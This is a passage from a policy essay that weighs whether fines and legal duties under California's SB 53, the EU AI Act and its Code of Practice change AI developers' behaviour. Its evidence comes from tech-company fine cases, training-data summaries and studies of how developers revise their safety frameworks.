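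SB 53's $1 million cap could have the same effect on a developer that used to worry about a vague threat of scandal. But the comparison is loose, because a developer that skips a test also risks a public lawsuit and claims under California's general laws, whereas the parents faced only a small charge. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine works this way, and they expect a very large one would have stopped the parents from coming late.

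The effect may also be fragile. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues repeated the study as a survey in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020) and found that fines did deter. Their respondents went back to their earlier behaviour when the fine ended, and there was little sign that it had weakened their sense of obligation. But people may describe themselves as more responsive to fines than they are in practice.

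### Large fines on technology companies

Technology companies offer a closer comparison, because they have large revenues and many lawyers. The table shows six well-known cases.

| Case | From opening to decision | Fine | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US privacy order (2019) | 16 months | $5 billion | Paid, and set up the privacy programme that the settlement required |
| Google, French cookie rules (2021) | About 7 months | €150 million | Added a button for refusing cookies |
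| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | 33 months | €1.2 billion | Appealed, and continued the transfers under a new EU–US arrangement |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act (2025) | 13 months | €500 million | Appealed, changed its terms and introduced new fees |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act (2025) | 13 months | €200 million | Appealed, and later agreed to offer users a new choice of ads |
| X, Digital Services Act (2025) | Almost 24 months | €120 million | Went to court to overturn the fine |

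Facebook's $5 billion fine was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, three times the share the AI Act allows. When news of the settlement broke in July 2019, the company's shares rose almost 2%, adding roughly $10 billion to its value. Investors had expected a large fine and were probably relieved that the settlement left the business intact. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the incentives behind the violations.

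The settlement did change how Facebook worked. The company had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, accept an outside assessor and have its chief executive certify compliance every quarter. Facebook, now called Meta, has since reported spending more than $8 billion on privacy. But in 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking this order as well, which Meta denied.

The French case produced the most direct change. The data protection regulator fined Google because its websites made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. It also threatened a further €100,000 for each day beyond three months that Google took to fix this. In April 2022 Google began introducing a "Reject all" button, first in France and then in the rest of Europe. The daily charge was tiny for Google, but the order named a specific fault that was cheap to fix. The order did not make Google careful about cookies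 in general, and the same regulator fined the company another €325 million in 2025, partly over cookies.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million (iClarified, *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025) for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and it fined Meta €200 million. Each fine was only about 0.14% of the company's annual revenue. If the Commission used the same fraction of its cap under the AI Act, it would fine OpenAI less than $6 million, out of a maximum of $392 million.

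Both companies still changed their products, at least in part because continued violations could have led to daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Apple revised its terms on the last day before such penalties became possible. It also added new commissions on sales made outside its store, so developers gained less than the decision had seemed likely to bring them. The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to impose daily penalties on model providers.

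The Commission fined X over its paid verification badges and the limited access it gave researchers and the public to its data. Within days X closed the Commission's advertising account, and it later challenged the fine in court.

Collecting a fine can take much longer than imposing it. A company that appeals to the EU courts can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying. In Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, a company does not have to pay a data protection fine until any appeal ends. The Irish regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in such fines by early 2026 but had collected only about €20 million.

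Some of the fastest changes involved no fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Apple opened iPhones in the EU to rival app stores in March 2024, when its duties under the Digital Markets Act began. These cases suggest that a credible threat to a product can work much faster than a fine, at least when the product is minor.

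Christoph argues that the early cases under the Digital Services Act changed platforms' behaviour even though none led to a fine in the first year. In this account, companies that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing findings. That is plausible, and the TikTok case supports it, but Christoph does not measure how much the platforms changed.

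### What companies tell investors

Annual reports and prospectuses list legal penalties among the risks to a business. These listings are weak evidence that the penalties deter companies, because US securities law gives companies a reason to mention any risk that investors might later sue over. Meta's annual reports, for example, list the maximum fines, as percentages of revenue, under several European laws, including those it has been accused of breaking.

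A week after the European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025, Meta told investors that changes the Commission might require to its advertising model could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as that summer. Those changes would cost Meta far more than the fine. A frontier developer would probably also worry more about a withdrawal order than about a fine.

If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's prospectus, the company's rivals influence the pace of its releases more than penalties do.

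### Signing the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gave developers an early choice about how to comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, a day before the Act's duties for models began. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. That list still included Mistral AI and all the leading American signatories, so the lower number does not reflect a retreat by major developers.

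Meta's refusal to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice was the most prominent. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list of signatories.

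Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The prospect of a fine may therefore have influenced who signed, a year before the Commission could impose one. Meta did not sign, although a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would come to several billion dollars.

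Signing has made little visible difference to what companies publish. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, organisations that had signed scored only marginally higher for documentation than those that had not. They did better mostly on information such as intended uses and licences, and little better on training data, energy use or reducing bias. The benchmark measures public documents, so it may miss information that signatories gave the AI Office privately.

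Meta's later behaviour also suggests that the law mattered more than signing a code. Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content five days before the labelling duties began, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. Those duties carry the same maximum fine as the rules for models and apply whether or not a company signs the code. Meta also published a summary of the training data for its Muse Spark model, as the AI Act requires.

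### Training-data summaries before and after enforcement

The duty to publish that summary is the best case so far for seeing what enforcement adds, although it is not a testing duty. It applied to new models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it, so the duty stayed the same as the date when fines could begin approached.

At first the leading developers did not comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both described their training data in far less detail than the official template, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Tech Policy Press' *How Big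 AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

More providers published summaries as the deadline approached. In mid-2026 Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, counted eleven models from seven providers on the official template, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing. By the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries, including ones from Anthropic and Mistral, and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab later found 80 summaries (*GPAI Training Transparency*). *GPAI Training Transparency* also says the AI Office was reportedly investigating compliance.

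The counts are not strictly comparable. Maynard counted models on the official template, the Dublin researchers may have searched harder, and every new model adds another summary to find. Companies also needed time to prepare the documents. But several of the world's richest companies ignored the duty for months and then complied around the same time, which is hard to explain unless the approaching start of enforcement played a part.

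The summaries are often poor. The AI Accountability Lab found some only by accident, on pages far from the model's other documentation, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The group also complains of vague and incomplete answers.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, had a similar result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents when it took effect in January 2026, even though the statute sets no penalty of its own. The state could probably still sue under the Unfair Competition Law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes Anthropic's document as the most detailed and Google's as a brief statement covering products from advertising to phones. None is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic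 stayed close to the law's wording, which requires only a "high-level summary". The companies roughly met that requirement, so a higher fine would not have produced more detail.

### Safety frameworks and tests

The law's effect on frontier safety is harder to see, because the leading developers were already doing much of what it requires. SB 53 includes a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks, in a passage reproduced by *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules and cases. Developers can also comply by including the required information in the reports they already publish with their models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

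Legislators chose these duties partly because the industry could accept them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, notes that modest proposals that mirrored industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. A developer that publishes a framework in 2026 may therefore be following the law, its own earlier policy or both.

The laws did lead companies to write new documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own framework, which later drew a complaint because it lacked risk tiers. The website TensorFeed describes these frameworks as commitments that a company "cannot quietly walk back", unlike its voluntary policies.

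*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Anthropic's compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026 and that the company had removed the first three from its website. Anthropic published a list of changes, but outsiders can no longer check it against the old texts.

Zhu also measured how openly developers revise their main safety frameworks. The study collected every public version from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Where a developer published an account of its changes, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from it. For 30%, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment that had changed. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

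The share of unidentified changes has not clearly fallen since SB 53 took effect. It was 60% among revisions completed before then and 67% among those completed afterwards, but there were only three revisions before and five after, so the increase could easily be chance. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu.

The same data are an early test of the worry that binding frameworks would make developers promise less. Of the existing commitments that developers changed, they weakened, removed or moved 78% before the law took effect and 72% after. Developers are loosening their promises, but there is no sign that the law has sped this up. Competition is a more likely cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally,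 and that some cited their competitors when they did so.

xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. In the last of them, between December 2025 and June 2026, it made 44 material changes, and 24 of these weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If xAI was a large developer at the time and this document was its framework under SB 53, the missing explanation looks like a violation of the duty to justify material changes. Zhu does not make that accusation, and the statute's idea of a material modification applies to the framework as a whole.

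The Future of Life Institute's assessment is somewhat more favourable. It reports that five leading American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but says these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds and independent audits. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Institute's ranking, and Zhu's data show 57 new commitments in Meta's 2026 revision, more than in any other revision. Meta had not signed the Code, so the promise of lighter treatment for signatories cannot explain these changes.

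Signing the Code did not guarantee a good grade either. Mistral, which signed all of it, and xAI, which signed the safety chapter, both got an F overall, below Meta's D+. The institute found that Mistral had not published a full safety framework. That does not prove a breach, because signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office under the Code, and the office may have seen more than the public has.

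None of this shows whether developers run more tests than they used to. The institute credits OpenAI with a broader set of evaluations and varied outside testing, but it stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules. Even without a law, more capable models and customers worried about hacking would have given developers reason to test more.

Incident reporting is a clearer case. The EU's rules probably led OpenAI to report to the AI Office on the German wiki, but they did not lead it to report on the RubyGems incident.

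### Legal duty, publicity and the size of the fine

Some of this evidence suggests that a legal duty and the attention it brings matter more than the size of the fine. Developers published training-data summaries before anyone had paid a fine, and they complied with a California law that sets no penalty. Simpson and colleagues point out that official action also threatens a company's reputation, which can strongly deter companies with public shareholders. When a duty is published, journalists and watchdog groups can check whether a company meets it, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework.

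But publicity has limits. People knew for months that the summaries were missing, and critics named the companies responsible, yet most of the leading developers didn't publish theirs until enforcement was close. The duty seems to have needed a credible penalty to be effective, even if the exact amount made little difference.

The opposing view is that companies treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, so they comply with rules that are cheap to follow, contest expensive ones, and pay if they lose. Apple's new commissions and investors' reaction to Facebook's settlement fit this view. Simpson and colleagues note that fines are often smaller than the harm the offence causes.

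The two views may describe different kinds of duty. Publishing a summary or adding a button costs a company little, so a modest threat is enough to make it comply. When a duty threatens an important source of revenue, a long fight is worthwhile for the company, and the size and speed of the sanction matter much more. Most of what frontier developers have done so far under the new laws costs them little. A two-week delay to finish a test could cost OpenAI about $192 million in revenue, so its willingness to publish a summary is weak evidence that it would hold back a model.
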